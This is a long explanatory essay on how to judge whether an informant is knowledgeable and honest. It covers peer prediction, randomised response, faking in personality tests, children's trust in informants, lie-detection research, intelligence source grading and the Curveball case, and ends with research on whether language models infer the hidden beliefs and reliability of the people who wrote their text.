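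Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed peer prediction, in which the organiser uses each source's report to predict what another source will say, and pays the first source according to how good that prediction was. The sources make no predictions themselves. Suppose two surveyors each inspect a house that has an even chance of being damp, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If one finds damp, there is a 68 per cent chance that the other does too (0.8² + 0.2²). When a surveyor reports damp, the organiser therefore gives a probability of 0.68 to the other reporting damp, and pays the first surveyor a fixed fee plus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what the other actually reports. If the other surveyor is honest, an honest report earns more on average than a false one, because the logarithm averages −0.63 rather than −0.90.

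But the surveyors could agree to report damp for every house without visiting any of them. Each would then add log 0.68, or −0.39, every time, which is better than honest work pays. Neither could gain by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium, and the organiser learns nothing from it. Some later schemes pay for agreement on the same house minus agreement between reports on different houses. Surveyors who always say "damp" would then earn nothing, while honest ones would earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 on average. To set the original payments, the organiser also needs to know the prior probability of damp and the surveyors' accuracy, neither of which the truth serum requires.

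### Respondents who hide their views

Survey researchers have less ambitious ways to deal with dishonest answers, some of which don't try to find out what any one person thinks. In one version of randomised response, a technique that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, each respondent secretly flips a coin, then says "yes" if it lands heads and answers honestly if it lands tails. Suppose 1,000 sellers use this method to say whether they have ever hidden a flood, and 600 say yes. About 500 of those answers come from sellers who got heads. The other 100 or so come from the roughly 500 sellers who got tails, so about 20 per cent of sellers have hidden a flood.

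A "yes" doesn't prove that a seller hid a flood, because only a third of those who say yes have done so. But the coin adds so much noise that the survey needs six times as many respondents to be as precise as honest answers to a direct question. The method also gives innocent sellers a reason to cheat, because only a "no" clears them completely. If just one in ten of the sellers who get heads said "no" anyway, there would be 550 "yes" answers and the estimate would fall from 20 per cent to 10. Ulf Böckenholt and Peter van der Heijden developed models in 2007 that allow for such self-protective answers.

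Pollsters can also ask respondents what share of their friends, family and acquaintances will vote for each candidate. In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, Mirta Galesic and colleagues (2018) found that this social-circle question predicted the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections better than asking people about their own vote. Joe Biden won the 2020 popular vote by 4.5 points. A University of Southern California poll had put him about ten points ahead based on how respondents said they would vote, but only five or six ahead based on the social-circle question.

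In 2024 the final polling averages had Kamala Harris about one point ahead nationally, and Donald Trump won the popular vote by 1.5 points. The Wall Street Journal reported that a French trader who made tens of millions of dollars betting on Trump had commissioned private polls that asked people how their neighbours would vote. He said the results strongly favoured Trump, but he didn't publish them, so outsiders can't tell how accurate they were or how much the neighbour question affected them. A single successful bet is also weak evidence for a polling method, especially as the public would probably never have heard of the bet if he had lost.

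Even the better-documented successes of social-circle questions don't show that voters were lying to pollsters. Such a question can reveal a view that people hide from interviewers but not from their friends. But it also gathers information about people who never answer polls, which would improve a forecast even if every respondent were honest. It would fail if people also hid their votes from their friends, or if respondents guessed their friends' votes wrongly.

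Other researchers try to model how people hide their honest answers. *Modeling Motivated Misreports to Sensitive Survey Questions* (Böckenholt, 2013) assumes that respondents first recall an honest answer and may then edit it before reporting it. For each question, a latent variable represents whether the person edited the answer, and the model specifies how editing shifts answers towards more desirable ones. Böckenholt applied the model to a large experiment and found that people who felt powerful tended to claim more knowledge than they had.

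In *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026) studied 1,824 people who took a personality test when applying to train as police officers in Germany. Their model allows each answer to be honest, edited to look better, or faked without regard to the applicant's real personality. A separate group had rated how desirable each possible answer would look in an applicant, and the model used these ratings to predict how fakers would answer. For some questions the most desirable answer was in the middle of the scale, so a faker would not always pick an extreme.

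The model also used the time each answer took. It estimated that 49 per cent of answers were honest, 26 per cent edited and 26 per cent pure faking. Pure faking was fastest, with a median of 4.7 seconds, compared with 5.9 for honest answers and 6.5 for edited ones. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether faking takes more or less time. It also means a simple cut-off for speed would not catch faking. About a third of the applicants seemed honest on every question, while most of those who faked switched between editing and pure faking.

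These labels are uncertain for individual answers. When Seitz and Ulitzsch simulated data for which they knew the right labels, the model classified only 63 per cent of answers correctly, and 59 per cent without the response times. They advise looking at overall patterns instead. There was no answer key for the real applicants, so the estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including that editing an answer takes longer than giving it honestly. An applicant who is as calm and conscientious as the ideal police officer, and who answers quickly, could look much like someone who is faking. Seitz and Ulitzsch suggest testing whether the corrected scores agree better with personality measures that are hard to fake, and whether those scores predict job performance.

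## How well do people judge whether an informant knows and is honest?

The statistical methods described so far need many sources or many answers. Most people have to judge an informant from a few remarks, without doing arithmetic. Even so, young children do part of what the models describe.

### Children choosing whom to believe

Pasquini et al. (2007) showed three- and four-year-olds films of two people naming familiar objects, one more accurately than the other. The same two people then gave conflicting names to an unfamiliar object, and the children said which name was right. Four-year-olds trusted the more accurate person in every condition, even when one had been right 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. Three-year-olds did so only when one of the two had made no mistakes, which suggests that they notice whether someone has made mistakes but not how many.

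A good record of knowledge doesn't help if the informant means to mislead. In a 2009 experiment by Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber, a puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a sweet, and then pointed to one of them. Before any warning, four-year-olds always chose the cup it pointed to. After they were told the puppet was a "big liar", about 77 per cent of them chose the other cup. Three-year-olds went on trusting the puppet after the same warning.

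Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built a model to explain results of both kinds. An informant in the model either knows the right label for an object or picks a belief at random, and either wants the child to share that belief or wants to prevent it. On hearing a label ℓ, the child uses Bayes' rule to infer the true label *s*, the informant's knowledge *k* and her helpfulness *h* all at once:

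P(*s*, *k*, *h* | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | *s*, *k*, *h*) × P(*s*) × P(*k*) × P(*h*)

Suppose that there are four possible labels, that a helpful informant always says what she believes and that an unhelpful one never does. The child starts out thinking that an informant is 60 per cent likely to be knowledgeable and 60 per cent likely to be helpful, and that neither trait changes. If the informant then names objects the child already knows, the probabilities change as follows:

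| Informant | At the start | After one right label | After one wrong label | After three wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows and is helpful | 36% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Knows and is unhelpful | 24% | 0% | 44% | 59% |
| Doesn't know | 40% | 22% | 56% | 41% |

One wrong label looks slightly more like ignorance than deceit, but three in a row look more like deceit, because someone guessing among four labels each time would probably get at least one of the three right.

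Shafto and colleagues report that neither a model without intent nor one without knowledge can account for the four-year-olds' behaviour, but they don't say how much worse each one fits. The model without intent can't explain the cup experiment because it treats a puppet that has looked under both cups as a perfect guide, whatever anyone says about its character, while the model without knowledge has to treat every wrong label as deliberate. The joint model's predictions correlated at 0.82 with the children's choices across four studies. For the cup experiment, however, the researchers represented the warning about the puppet by setting its prior probability of being helpful to 0.1. The experiment therefore shows that four-year-olds can act on information about intent, but not that they would have inferred the puppet's intent from its behaviour.

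In the model, the change between ages three and four comes from what children expect of other people. The best fit for four-year-olds was a weak assumption that 60 per cent of informants are helpful, and for three-year-olds it was a firmer assumption that 90 per cent are. A warning alone is not enough to make a child give up the firmer assumption. Shafto and colleagues accept that three-year-olds may simply not have known what "liar" means. But they point to another study, in which three-year-olds were as willing to ask someone who had named nothing as someone who had named everything correctly, as if they assumed that strangers are helpful.

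Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, later fitted the model to experiments on people from eight months old to adulthood. Reasoning about intent clearly developed with age, but reasoning about knowledge hardly changed. They also describe an experiment in which an informant pointed to the wrong cup ten times in a row and repeatedly fooled three-year-olds. The children did better when the informant marked a cup with an object instead of pointing, so part of their difficulty may be that a pointing finger is hard to ignore.

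All these children had a record or a warning to go on. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, tested children who had neither. One speaker said only things that had to be true, such as "a dibleur is a dibleur", and another made claims that the children couldn't check, such as "a dibleur is a bird". Children as young as four preferred to learn from the second speaker, unless her claims were clearly false. Preferring the more informative speaker is a sensible way to look for knowledge, but a confident liar can exploit it by supplying plenty of detail.

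Adults also usually believe a confident source over a hesitant one. In research that Barbara Spellman described in the talk reported by the Association for Psychological Science, this preference reversed once both sources had made a mistake. People then put more trust in the source who had been unsure about the point she got wrong, presumably because her doubts had proved justified.

### An honest mistake or a lie?

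Adults find it much harder to quantify possible deceit. Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019), in *Deception in evidential reasoning*, asked 180 people in the UK to imagine investigating whether a suspect was a mob's hitman. There was a 10 per cent chance that he was. Two inspectors would report on him, each right 95 per cent of the time if honest. But there was a 10 per cent chance that both worked for the mob, in which case they knew the truth and would always lie about it.

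Bayes' rule gives these answers once the inspectors have reported:

| Inspectors' reports | Chance that they are corrupt | Chance that he is the hitman |
|---|---|---|
| Both say he is the hitman | 52% | 47% |
| Both say he isn't | 1% | 1% |
| They disagree | 0% | 10% |

The suspect is probably innocent, so honest inspectors would nearly always clear him. Corrupt inspectors would clear him only if he were guilty. When both inspectors clear him, participants should therefore become less suspicious of the inspectors. But only 10 per cent of participants said that the chance of corruption had fallen, although a third would have said so by choosing at random among "increased", "decreased" and "same". On average, their estimates of it rose. When both inspectors accused the suspect, the estimates rose too little. Pilditch and colleagues call this base-rate neglect, because participants ignored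 how likely each report was before anyone made it.

Corrupt inspectors would both have told the same lie, so participants who saw the inspectors disagree should have ruled out corruption. They still put the chance of it at 25 per cent on average.

Participants next received a report from a forensic expert and then one from an eyewitness, both independent of the inspectors. The chance of corruption should fall if these reports backed the inspectors and rise if they contradicted them. Where the inspectors had agreed with each other, between 56 and 77 per cent of participants, depending on the group and the stage, now got the direction right. Most groups' numerical estimates were still far from correct. Participants remained too suspicious of inspectors who had cleared the suspect and not suspicious enough of those who had accused him.

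The second stage was also easier. Participants only had to recognize that contradiction makes a witness less credible, whereas the first stage required them to compare reports with what an honest inspector would have said. The scenario may also have exaggerated the errors, since people who read about a possible mob link in a short puzzle have some reason to think it will matter. Pilditch and colleagues advise investigators to expect large errors until independent evidence arrives.

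### Telling lies from demeanour

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without special training or equipment. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements lasting just under a minute. Across all the studies, people were right 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, partly because they called more than half of all statements true.

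About half of the statements in most of these studies were lies. If only one in ten is a lie, and people judge lies and truths as they did in the studies, then 1,000 statements divide up like this:

| | Judged a lie | Judged true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| Truths | 351 | 549 | 900 |

Only 47 of the 398 statements judged to be lies are lies, so the judgement has raised the probability of a lie from 10 to 12 per cent. These judges would be right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for someone who believed everything. People might well be less suspicious where lies are rare, and so make fewer false accusations, but they would probably miss more lies too. Bond and DePaulo found that in studies where people caught more of the lies, they also tended to disbelieve more of the truths.

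Professional experience doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people. People's confidence in their judgments was also unrelated to their accuracy. Bond and DePaulo later looked for individuals who were unusually good at catching liars. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best scored about 75 per cent, no higher than the top score expected if that many people had simply guessed.

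Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, found that people generally rely on the right signs when judging whether someone is lying, but that these signs are only very weakly related to lying. This is evidence against the explanation that people are poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, such as fidgeting and averted eyes. If so, better training in what to look for would make little difference.

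Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, argues that some speakers' demeanour is misleading because they habitually seem more or less honest than they are. For example, people may think an honest autistic person is lying and believe a friendly, confident liar. On this view, a house buyer who studies the seller's face learns mainly about the seller's manner, not her honesty.

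### Believing by default

According to Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people rarely consider whether someone is lying to them. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, he explains that people are usually honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that listeners believe them without weighing the evidence unless something, such as an obvious motive, triggers suspicion. This leaves people open to occasional deception, but Levine thinks the efficiency of ordinary conversation is worth it.

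The theory also implies a criticism of the laboratory studies, because an experimenter who asks whether a statement is a lie prompts people to consider that it might be. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* maintains that without this prompt, people's accuracy at spotting lies as they hear them is close to zero. If so, Bond and DePaulo's figure of 47 per cent greatly overstates how well people spot lies in everyday life.

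Chris Street objects that people don't need a default. In his adaptive lie detector account, they use whatever evidence they have, and when it is weak they make an informed guess that the speaker is honest, because most speakers are. If, as in the figures above, one statement in ten is a lie and a suspicious manner raises the chance of a lie only to 12 per cent, the best policy is still to believe the speaker.

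The two theories are hard to tell apart because, as Levine and Street (2024) acknowledge in *Lie–truth judgments*, they make many of the same predictions about behaviour. They disagree about whether a listener weighs evidence before believing a speaker. Researchers can't easily find out by asking listeners whether they had considered that the speaker might be lying, because the question would put the idea into their heads.

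Neither theory suggests that people should simply be more suspicious. Stel and van Dijk (2021) report in *Response* that participants they had made distrustful judged both lies and truths less accurately. In an experiment by Yaacov Schul and colleagues, judges learned beforehand that no more than a third of the events they would see were deceptive. They would have been right at least 67 per cent of the time if they had called every event truthful, but they tried to pick out the deceptive ones and were right less than 60 per cent of the time.

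### Motive and context

People do much better when they know why someone might lie. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, had 32 students describe either their favourite or least favourite high-school course. Each student could say they liked the course or disliked it. One answer let them leave at once, and the other meant spending another 15 minutes watching a clock. For half of the students, the answer that let them leave was a lie. All 32 students gave the answer that let them leave.

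Other students then judged who had lied, with different information in each condition:

| What the judges saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| The description, with sound | 58% |
| The description, without sound | 51% |
| The instructions setting out the incentive | 97% |
| The instructions, then the description with sound | 99% |
| The instructions, then the description without sound | 76% |

Judges who saw the instructions and then a silent film did worse than those who saw only the instructions. The instructions were an almost perfect guide to who was lying, but judges who also saw the film relied partly on uninformative gestures instead. Bond and colleagues think people find non-verbal signs of lying so appealing that they use them even when they have much better evidence.

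These figures overstate what a motive can reveal in ordinary life. The incentive predicted every answer, and Bond and colleagues admit that real incentives seldom do. The instructions also indicated whether the course was a favourite, so judges who heard them and then heard the student claim to dislike a favourite course could have spotted the lie without thinking about motives. Outside the laboratory, the listener has yet to find out the truth. Bond and colleagues give the example of a man on trial for murder, who has a strong motive to deny it whether or not he did it. His denial is therefore weak evidence about his guilt.

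Other kinds of background information also help. Sanchez summarises eight experiments by Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) in which judges who saw only the speaker's behaviour were right 57 per cent of the time, and those who also had information about the context were right 75 per cent. The context might be what people normally do in such a situation, or the first report on a criminal case, which lets judges check a statement against something other than the speaker's manner. But Bond and colleagues note that the information alone didn't raise accuracy in the first experiment. In a later one, judges improved after the researchers had motivated them and explained what the information meant.

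Background information can also bias people towards disbelief. O'Connor, Lyon and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond 50%*, found that adults judged child witnesses more accurately when they heard the child's own account along with background on the event and on possible coaching. But when the researchers gave specific details of the coaching, the adults were too ready to conclude that a child was lying. A simpler description of the coaching removed this bias and reduced accuracy only slightly.

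Levine advises interviewers to ignore demeanour, investigate before they interview, and ask questions whose answers they can check. His article is an opinion piece, but the advice fits these results and suits people who have time to investigate, such as intelligence officers.

### Grading secret sources

Many intelligence services grade reports from human sources with a version of the Admiralty code, which uses a letter and a number. The letter shows the source's reliability, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F if nobody can yet judge it. The number shows the information's credibility, from 1 (completely credible) to 5 (improbable), with 6 if nobody can yet judge it. A proven agent's report of something very unlikely might therefore be graded A5.

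*From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on intelligence methods, treats the letter as roughly a likelihood and the number as a prior. On that reading, the code records both inputs to Bayes' rule but doesn't combine them. Suppose a B means a source who is right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If a claim was 50 per cent likely beforehand, a report from this source that it is true raises that to 80 per cent. If the claim was 5 per cent likely, the same report raises it to only 17 per cent. An officer who sees only the two grades gets neither result and can't tell whether a B3 deserves more belief than a C2.

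Analysts also disagree about what the grades mean, and there is no agreed figure for "usually reliable". The essay quotes a warning by David Mandel and Philip Tetlock that one analyst may treat reliability as the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, while another treats it as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. These probabilities can differ greatly. In the table of 1,000 statements, 47 per cent of the lies are judged to be lies, but only 12 per cent of the statements judged to be lies actually are.

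Most sources reportedly get a B2. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel (2019) relay the explanation that raters find B2 safe because it makes the information sound valuable without sounding overconfident. This clustering suggests that raters form one general impression and use it for both the letter and the number. It could also mean that services mostly circulate fairly plausible reports from fairly good sources.

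A 2003 NATO standard tried to base reliability ratings on how often a source had been right before. But a source may have given too few reports for a meaningful average, and an adversary can build up a good record before telling an important lie. The standard also gives its top credibility rating to information that another source has confirmed, while the lower ratings depend on how well a report fits what analysts already believe. *From Unreliable Sources* objects that this confuses independent evidence with prior opinion. Such a scale can also penalise a good source for reporting something surprising, and the essay notes that Israeli intelligence ignored human sources who warned of Egypt's attack in 1973.

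David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, wanted analysts to ask more precise questions. He separated a source's competence, which includes whether she had access to what she describes, from her credibility. Credibility has three parts:

- Veracity is whether the source believes what she is reporting.
- Objectivity is whether she formed that belief from what she observed, and not from what she expected or wanted.
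- Observational sensitivity is whether her senses were good enough, in the conditions at the time, to pick up what she says she observed.

Suppose three house sellers each say that their basement has never flooded. The first remembers a flood and is lying, so she lacks veracity. The second saw a wet floor but persuaded herself that it was condensation, so she lacks objectivity. The third only glanced down the stairs with the light off, so she lacks observational sensitivity. A buyer would need to ask each of them something different. Small doubts about the three qualities also add up quickly. If a seller has each quality with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that she has all three is only 73 per cent.

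*From Unreliable Sources* points out that the list can't be complete and that some items on such lists aren't necessary. For example, a version by Gheorghe Tecuci and colleagues (2016) requires the source to understand the information, but a mole may pass genuine secrets through a colleague who thinks they are false.

### Curveball

The case of the Iraqi defector known as Curveball shows what can happen when nobody establishes whether an informant is knowledgeable and honest. The US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction described his case in its March 2005 report. He was a chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, and he claimed to have worked on a secret project to make biological weapons in mobile laboratories. German intelligence questioned him and passed on what he said. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service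 circulated almost 100 reports based on his account. The commission found that the service had not tried to establish whether he was truthful, because it saw its role as only passing information on.

The Americans knew little about his access, since the Germans would not let them question him. An American official met him in May 2000 for a medical test that might have shown exposure to biological agents, but the results were inconclusive. The official noticed that he seemed hungover and that he spoke good English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. His request for asylum gave him an obvious reason to make himself sound valuable.

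Doubts about Curveball's honesty grew in 2002. Another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting but considered some of his behaviour typical of fabricators. A CIA division chief said that a German official warned him that autumn that Curveball might be making things up. In October a national intelligence estimate nevertheless stated that Iraq had mobile facilities for producing biological agents, and in February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described them to the United Nations. Senior CIA officials later told the commission that they did not remember hearing the division chief's warnings.

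After the invasion, investigators in Iraq found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started work on the project. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports two months later. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein, a different motive from the one his asylum claim suggested.

*From Unreliable Sources* attributes the belief that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories to analysts who trusted a source without asking how plausible his story was beforehand. That explanation seems incomplete, because his story fitted what they already believed. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and the essay says that analysts had good reason at first to suspect it still had such weapons. Because they already thought this likely, their prior beliefs didn't protect them from trusting him, and each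 report that matched those beliefs made him seem more credible. When satellite images showed a wall where the laboratories were supposed to drive in and out, analysts suggested that Iraq had put it there to deceive them.

The worst mistake was to infer access from detail. Analysts believed Curveball largely because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound, but a trained chemical engineer could have produced such descriptions whether or not he had ever seen a mobile laboratory. They were good evidence of his expertise, but as evidence that he had been there, their likelihood ratio was not far above 1. His employment dates would have been much better evidence, but nobody checked them before the war. Other sources seemed to confirm his account, but the Pentagon's intelligence agency had already labelled one of them a fabricator in May 2002, and that source's claims still appeared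 in the October estimate.

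## Do language models infer the hidden state of the people whose text they predict?

Analysts could in principle have checked Curveball's employment dates before the war, but a language model in training has only text. It uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that might come next. Training adjusts the model to reduce its log loss on the tokens that actually followed, across an enormous amount of human writing.

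Nobody tells a language model who wrote a passage, what that person knew or what they wanted. But these facts affect which words come next, so a model that inferred them should predict better.

### Why predicting text might mean modelling its writer

It can be harder to predict what someone will write than to write it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) imagines a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model that sees the product first has to factor it to predict the primes.

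Human error works the same way. People make slips without trying, but predicting a particular slip requires knowing the person well enough to see it coming. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can play someone's mistakes without being prone to them herself. He concludes that working out exactly who is talking is harder than talking, and that the training task keeps rewarding greater ability beyond the human level.

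His argument is about what training rewards, but a model may not learn all of it. A model that can't factor large numbers will predict those lines badly. It may also predict common mistakes by counting them, as the record-keeper did with sellers' answers, without inferring why people make them.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) makes the more testable claim that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect the text the models generate.

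His simplest demonstration uses an imaginary encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe one set of propositions, another third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both. Each article consists of ten propositions its author believes and has no byline. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles. He then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input, to identify which kind of author wrote an article.

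Five propositions into an article, the probe was right 98 per cent of the time. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, that is about as good as any reader could do, because an author who believes everything will take the first five propositions from a single set one time in sixteen, and the text then doesn't show which kind of author wrote it. Andreas could also control the network. When he set its starting state to the average for authors of the first kind, 89 per cent of its output matched their beliefs.

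The articles the network generates contradict each other, so it makes little sense to ask what the network as a whole believes. It has learned which beliefs go together in one author.

Andreas describes a similar result with real text. Alec Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. The activation of a single unit predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit at a high value made the network write praise, and fixing it at a low value made it write complaints.

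Experiments like these can support three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Information about the writer is present in the model's activations. A successful probe is enough to show this.
- The model uses that information. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.
- The model represents honesty as such, and not just something that usually accompanies it, such as accuracy or a formal style. Testing this requires cases in which the two come apart.

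The review experiment shows that the model had information about a reviewer's expressed attitude and used it. It doesn't show whether the model inferred the reviewer's honesty, because a paid reviewer and a delighted customer can express the same attitude.

### A truth bit shared by two statements

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model might learn to separate true statements from false ones without labels because true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. A model that detects one false statement should then assign a higher probability to others.

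One test of this used artificial data in which each line contains two statements, such as one about a country's capital followed by one about a person's nationality. A single hidden bit determines whether the line is truthful. With probability ρ it is, and both answers are correct. Otherwise, both answers are random.

Suppose there are *n* possible answers, where *n* is large, and the model has memorised the correct ones. If it knows the hidden bit, it loses nothing on the second answer of a truthful line and log *n* on that of a random line, which averages (1 − ρ) log *n*. If it ignores the bit, it has to give the correct answer a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over the others. It then loses −log ρ on truthful lines and log *n* − log(1 − ρ) on random ones. Knowing the bit therefore saves, on average,

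H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This saving is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, 0.72 bits when it is 0.8 and 0.08 bits when it is 0.99. A model can get nearly all of it, because a random first answer is almost always wrong, and a wrong first answer shows that the line is random.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on data of this kind, with ρ at 0.99 and 512 possible answers. The models memorised the correct answers within the first 1,000 batches of examples. They then predicted the correct second answer with near certainty even when the first answer was wrong. A probe could separate truthful lines from random ones only after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the models became less confident about the second answer when the first was wrong. Memorisation presumably came first because a model can't recognise a wrong answer until it has learned the right one.

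In the simplest version, the researchers could see that the network does this by adding contributions from the first subject and the first answer. If the answer is correct, the contributions largely cancel, leaving a shorter vector than a wrong answer would. The network then rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies whatever remains in the short one, including the prediction of the second answer. A correct first statement therefore makes the network more confident about the second.

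The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, on sentences about which languages people speak. It gave the correct language a probability about four and a half times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. A probe separated true sentences from false ones with over 95 per cent accuracy in the middle and later layers. Shifting the activations in the direction of "true" tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences, which is evidence that the model uses this information.

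The model may just be continuing a pattern after two sentences that pair people with the wrong languages, so the result doesn't show that it had formed a view of the writer. The mechanism found in the small network may not apply to other models either. In saved versions of another model, Pythia 6.9B, the researchers found no sign that rescaling produced the separation between true and false contexts. The ability to separate them grew slowly as the model learned more facts.

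To show that falsehoods cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a collection of articles with a label for each event. Among events labelled as certain, 2.09 per cent were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

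But the "certain-false" label seems to mark events that the text describes as not having happened, rather than false assertions. Li and colleagues told their annotators to judge each event from the text alone, and prompted the AI model that did some of the initial sorting to look for negations. An honest article about a cancelled festival might contain several "certain-false" events, such as a concert that didn't take place, while a hoax about an invented festival might contain none. The figures could therefore be the same even if every article in the collection were true.

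The pattern is also weak. If one event in an article has the label, the chance that another has it rises from 2.1 to 4.3 per cent. Knowing one label therefore reduces uncertainty about the other by only about 0.0003 bits. Falsehoods may plausibly cluster by author, but testing this would require a collection in which someone had checked the assertions against the facts.

### Tracking a hidden state that changes

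The hidden bit stays the same throughout a line, but a writer's situation can change partway through a text. A predictor can account for such changes by keeping a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden state that it updates as it reads the text.

Suppose a company sometimes pays a columnist to promote it, and there is a 5 per cent chance that she switches between being paid and unpaid from one sentence to the next. She praises the company in 60 per cent of her sentences when she is paid and 30 per cent when she isn't. A reader who starts at even odds should be 67 per cent sure that she is being paid after one sentence of praise. The chance of a switch before the next sentence lowers this to 65 per cent, and a second sentence of praise raises it to 79 per cent.

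Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers do something similar. They generated sequences of symbols from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. They trained small transformers on these sequences and could then read the correct belief state from the activations with a linear formula. However, a single hidden process generated all of these sequences, whereas many things shape ordinary writing at once.

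In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tried to close some of this gap. He had one language model write ordinary-looking text while he nudged its activations at every token in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was the hidden state. It had a 95 per cent chance of staying the same from one token to the next, and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. He generated 400,000 short documents this way and trained a much smaller model on them from scratch, without telling it about the eight states.

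A probe of the small model's activations identified the current state 58 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. An ideal observer, who knew the rules of the ring and exactly how each nudge changed the first model's word choices, was right 76 per cent of the time. Even that observer had little evidence, because each token carried only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of information about the state. A typical stretch of 20 tokens therefore supplied 1.4 to 2.9 bits, less than the 3 bits needed to identify one of eight equally likely states.

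Jerpelea trained two more small models as controls. The first was trained on text without nudges. The probe still did better than chance on it, because the eight directions correspond to features of ordinary language, but it could hardly recover the ideal observer's probabilities. The second was trained on text with the same eight nudges, except that the state jumped to any of the other seven instead of to a neighbour. The probe identified the state 52 per cent of the time in that model, so most of the original model's success came from recognising the nudges themselves.

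The remaining advantage seems to come from information about which states tend to follow which. Jerpelea found that the ring model and the jumping model did equally well on the opening stretch of each document, before the state first changed. He also compared the average activations for each state with all 2,520 possible ways to arrange eight states in a ring. The true arrangement fitted the ring model's activations best, but it did not stand out in either control.

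These results show that a model can pick up a hidden cause of natural-looking text and learn something about how that cause changes. They don't show that the model uses this information, because Jerpelea didn't test the effect of altering the activations. The planted variable also isn't a mental state. He chose directions that were unrelated to each other and hard to recognise, and being in a given state doesn't involve wanting or knowing anything. It is still an extrapolation to say that models track a columnist's motives in the same way.

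Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a transformer forms a belief state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can look back at earlier words, so it doesn't have to compress them into a summary. They add a second training task, predicting the model's own next internal state, and prove that a model that mastered both tasks would have to form belief states.

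### Learning more from reliable sources

Readers more readily believe new claims from a newspaper they have found accurate than from one they have found inaccurate. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can produce a similar difference in a language model.

Researchers gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a model on questions and answers that used only the aliases. Separate documents defined the aliases, and each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the other tag never did. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, again using both tags but without any questions. Afterwards, the model answered questions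 about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag.

The effect was small, but it appeared in several model families and became noticeable at about a billion parameters. The second round of training didn't reward it, since the model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but the first round had changed how much the model learned from each source.

A good record could also outweigh direct evidence. In one version, the reliable tag's definitions were right for only 95 per cent of aliases, and the other tag's were wrong for 95 per cent. When asked who an alias referred to, the model relied more on the tag than on whether the definition agreed with the questions and answers it had seen. A source that was usually right could therefore pass off an occasional falsehood as true, as Sobel's reputation-builder does.

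On questions that asked for the person's name, the model did even better with definitions that carried a third tag it had never seen than with those that carried the reliable tag. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had come to trust the reliable tag. The first round of training may have taught it to discount the unreliable tag more than to favour the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain the result, and it didn't occur when they combined the two rounds of training.

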